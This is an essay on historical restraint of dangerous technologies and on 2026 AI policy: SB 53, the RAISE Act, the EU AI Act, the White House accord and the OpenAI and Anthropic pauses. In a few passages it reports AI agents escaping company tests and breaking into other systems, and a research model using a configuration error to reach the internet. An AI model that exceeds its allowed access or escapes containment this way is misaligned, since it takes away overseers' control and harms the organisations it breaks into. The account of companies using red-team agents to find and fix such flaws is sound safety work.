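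It is hard to know how tempted anyone was, even in the investigated cases. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved society billions or trillions of dollars, but most of that money would not have gone to Pfizer or Moderna. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also describes how quickly restraint can end. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

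In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, uses a much broader rule and includes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built for almost any reason. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation. Because they include cases like the sawmills, the total is not a count of dangers avoided through caution.

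Lack of interest can look like restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and stored little energy, and that may be enough to explain it. To tell the two apart, historians can check whether the technology would have worked, who would have profited, and what decision-makers wrote in private. They can also look for a comparison case with the same opportunity and fewer scruples, such as the Soviet Union for biological weapons.

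Maas also warns about the opposite mistake. When a government drops a weapon because of its risks, people may later assume that the weapon would never have worked. Abandoned projects also leave few traces, so any list will miss some. In *No True Scotland*, he compares them to the giant wooden towers of ancient Peshawar, which were taller than almost anything in Rome but burned down, so historians have to guess what they looked like.

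### Missing failures

A longer list of successes would still not show how often restraint works. Suppose people held back ten dangerous technologies. If twelve technologies needed restraint, the success rate is 83%, but if 500 did, it is 2%. Neither Grace nor Maas claims to have measured a rate, and their lists couldn't provide one, because they include only technologies that somebody held back.

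To estimate how often people change their behaviour in response to technological risk, a researcher would have to choose a set of dangers before looking at the outcomes, and include failures such as leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades after doctors warned about it in the 1920s. Some apparent successes would also really be failures. In 1988 a researcher could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly running a large biological weapons programme.

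The rate would also depend on the definition of success, as the three biological cases show.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Who could check | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Colleagues and funders | None |
| Biological weapons | Governments | No inspectors | A Soviet programme lasting about 20 years after signature |
| Heritable genome editing | Biologists and fertility clinics | Regulators, hospitals and journals | Three children from one team |

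Most of those involved probably held back in all three cases, but the pause is the only one in which nobody broke the rule. Restraint by most people is enough to count as success against a danger like ozone loss, where a few cheats do limited damage, but not against a virus that could start a pandemic from a single laboratory.

### Disasters that nobody could record

Historians can study only the dangers that someone survived to write about. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors alone.

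If 1,000 worlds each faced ten dangers that could kill everyone, and each world had a 90% chance of surviving each danger, about 349 would survive all ten. If the chance were 50%, about one would. Historians in any surviving world would find the same record of ten dangers and ten escapes, whether their world had been fairly safe or extremely lucky. Some philosophers call this effect the "anthropic shadow".

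They disagree about how much it matters. Survival is about 350 times more likely in the safer set of worlds, so on one view people who are alive have good evidence that the dangers were mild. On another view, their survival is not evidence either way, since they could not have observed anything else.

The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If an engineered microbe had caused an epidemic in 1980, we would know about it, so the clean record of recombinant DNA is real evidence of safety. Known smaller accidents, such as the one at Sverdlovsk, can also suggest how likely larger ones are.

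### From "never" to a probability

The 1974 pause and the phase-out of CFCs each refute the claim that people will never change their behaviour, if "never" is taken literally. But a single success is compatible with any chance of success above zero. If people faced 100 separate dangers and had only a 3% chance of restraining themselves each time, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A pessimist who says "almost never" should therefore expect a few successes and needn't change her mind because of Asilomar.

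The circumstances of a new danger are probably a better guide to whether people will hold back than an overall rate of restraint. The biologists of 1974 were a small group who shared a funder and had no products to lose, and waiting a few months did them little harm. Maas finds that states and companies have more often held back on their own when a technology would take many steps to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profits along the way. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which makes restraint less likely.

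AI Impacts adds that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint that worked as well as it has for nuclear power would still be inadequate. Partial restraint helps with nuclear power because a country that builds half as many stations produces about half as much waste.

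## How opinion has turned into rules for AI

In polls since at least 2023, most Americans have said they want AI slowed down or regulated. By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law on how companies develop the most powerful AI systems, although several states and the European Union had rules. American politicians were either ignoring the public or taking about as long as they usually do to act on public opinion. Research on other issues gives some idea of how long they usually take.

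### From opinion to policy

Voters can replace politicians, or politicians can change course because they fear losing their seats. Politicians only have this fear if they expect voters to remember the issue on election day, so its prominence matters a great deal. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the public paid no attention, because politicians relied on managers' expertise. Managers lost much of that advantage once the issue became prominent.

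Organised groups keep working between elections, drafting bills, paying for advertising and following proposals through committees that most voters have never heard of. Disasters can also speed up reform. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that reform happens when people recognise a problem, somebody has already worked out a remedy, and politicians have a reason to act. He called this a policy window and warned that it soon closes.

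In 1962, for example, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten American drug law was in trouble when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a version of the bill within months. One of its main provisions made companies prove that their drugs work. Thalidomide had worked well as a sedative, but the provision went into the law because reformers already had it ready.

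### How often the public gets what it wants

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often on salient issues. But policy can move towards the majority's view and still not match it. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). States with more liberal opinions on an issue tended to have more liberal policies on it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

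*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is much more pessimistic. For 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy, they checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which side the major interest groups took. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of adoption rose between the lowest and highest levels of support in the data.

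| Who supported the change | Considered alone | After allowing for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 64 | 3 |
| Affluent citizens | 81 | 76 |
| Interest groups | 59 | 56 |

The 3 in the last column is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so average citizens seem to have had no influence of their own.

Critics point out that average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things (the correlation is 0.78), which makes it hard to separate their influence with a statistical model. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases. In the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

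Gilens and Page reply that people who get their way only because richer people agree with them are lucky rather than influential. That is a fair point about democracy, but it matters less for the unwillingness belief, which is about whether policy changes at all. Their more relevant finding is that when four-fifths of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time. If AI is typical, a very popular proposal is more likely to fail than to pass in that time, but it still has a good chance.

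### The calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from company tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. That July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automated research could speed up AI development until people could no longer understand or control the results. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of "deliberately" pacing automated AI research, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It called for an international effort because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

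On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reported that he suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. It also reported that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

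OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They didn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

The main measures in place or on the way by early December were these.

| Measure | Kind | Who can enforce it | Status |
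|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois laws on therapy and hiring | Binding | State agencies | In force since August 2025 and January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding | European Commission | Fines possible since August 2026 |
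| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | Six companies signed in September 2026 |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Voluntary | Nobody | Unwritten, from November 2026 |
| OpenAI's training pause | Temporary | OpenAI | Ended on 1 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's training delay | Temporary | Anthropic | Due to end in January 2027 at the earliest |

### State and European laws

California's SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. Most of these companies already published safety policies, so the law changed their behaviour less than it seems to, mainly by making it harder for them to ignore those policies. Anthropic supported the bill, which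 no doubt helped it pass. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law isn't in force yet, so the most it can have done so far is make companies prepare.

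Law in Illinois has changed behaviour more clearly, though on a narrower subject. Since August 2025 the state has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and some companies responded by blocking users in the state from their therapy apps. A second law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

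The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the incidents of 2026 can't explain it, but ChatGPT's success pushed lawmakers to add the rules on general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024.

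In the United States, companies and the White House have tried to stop states from making AI rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to a count by CCIA, a technology trade group, cited in the same article.

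In Utah, a Republican safety bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back next session.

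### Promises without penalties

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. It asks companies to maintain four kinds of oversight, which IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* lists as internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

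The accord may matter more later. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court could then hold a careless company to that standard. So far, nobody has shown that the accord changed what any of the six companies does. Incidents and public worry gave the president a reason to hold a ceremony, and the companies' interests help explain why they signed an accord that carries no penalties.

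The US–China talks have produced even less that anyone could check. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel, like the nuclear hotline of 1963, doesn't require either side to give anything up.

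After the two presidents met again on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

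### Eleven days and six weeks

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

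An incident clearly caused OpenAI's pause, and the pause led to repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety groups, had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay its next model, starting training in January instead of November, but he said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, but smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

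The company also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. If each new model takes 120 days to develop and the wait stops all progress towards the next one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and the 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would lengthen it by 75%. Both figures are upper limits, because a company can keep working with its older models during the wait.

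Company interests may have influenced the delay too. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slower development would suit the AI companies because each new model costs more to build, and a slower pace makes it easier for investors to see how the companies could become profitable. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, which shows that a short delay needn't ruin a company's share price. The rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day.

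### The midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, against 173 for the Republicans, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but Democrats would probably have made gains even if nobody had mentioned AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran (The Straits Times' *US midterms*).

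Politicians' beliefs about the result may matter more than its cause. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who won after campaigning on unease about data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would now fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared the AI industry's money.

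That money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants strict regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. (It shares its name with the London polling firm that worked for Politico.) According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These rates are weak evidence of whose money worked, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

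Campaign spending didn't always win elections or secure candidates' support for the donors' policies. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a congressional primary in June although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

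The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need two-thirds of both chambers, which means 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than they have.

The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Since the election, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it so that it wouldn't override stricter state laws, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. The Democrats' gains have therefore made the bill stronger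 but may lose it the Republican votes it needs.

A bill on energy permits and data centres has advanced further in Congress. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take it up. Both parties had backed the bill before the election. It includes protections for people's electricity bills, which many voters already worry about.

### Why competition may win

AI companies compete for customers and investors, and governments compete for power. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company ten weeks ahead of a rival can pause for six weeks and keep a four-week lead, but if it pauses for six months, it falls behind. Someone who expects competition to win would therefore predict that a well-known AI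 company might pause for 11 days or six weeks.

Trump has shown no interest in a slowdown. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Bessent said American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) describe profit as another obstacle, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they called for restraint.

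An agreement among the companies to slow down could also be illegal, because a court might treat competitors who do this as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a deal would be lawful.

The usual reply is that this is an argument for a law, because binding rules would remove both the advantage that a less careful company gains and the legal risk of an agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that such rules would amount to "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the cost and small ones can't. His objection depends on which developers the law covers. The FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, while Amodei's essay leaves the threshold to regulators.

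The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture theory, and his reasoning is similar to Culpepper's. Companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public, and business loses power as an issue becomes more salient. But not all of the process is public. In August the White House met the biggest companies to clarify the rules for advanced models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported what her sources said about the rules. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised changes after criticism, as one would expect from Tabarrok's argument.

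Rivalry with China leaves more room for restraint than Trump's speeches suggest. Bessent, who wants American companies to stay ahead, also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a delay of some months wouldn't cost the United States its lead. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said in November that he and Xi both wanted regulations. And whatever Trump thinks, companies already have to follow California's law, unless a court or Congress strikes it down, and the European Union's if they sell in Europe.
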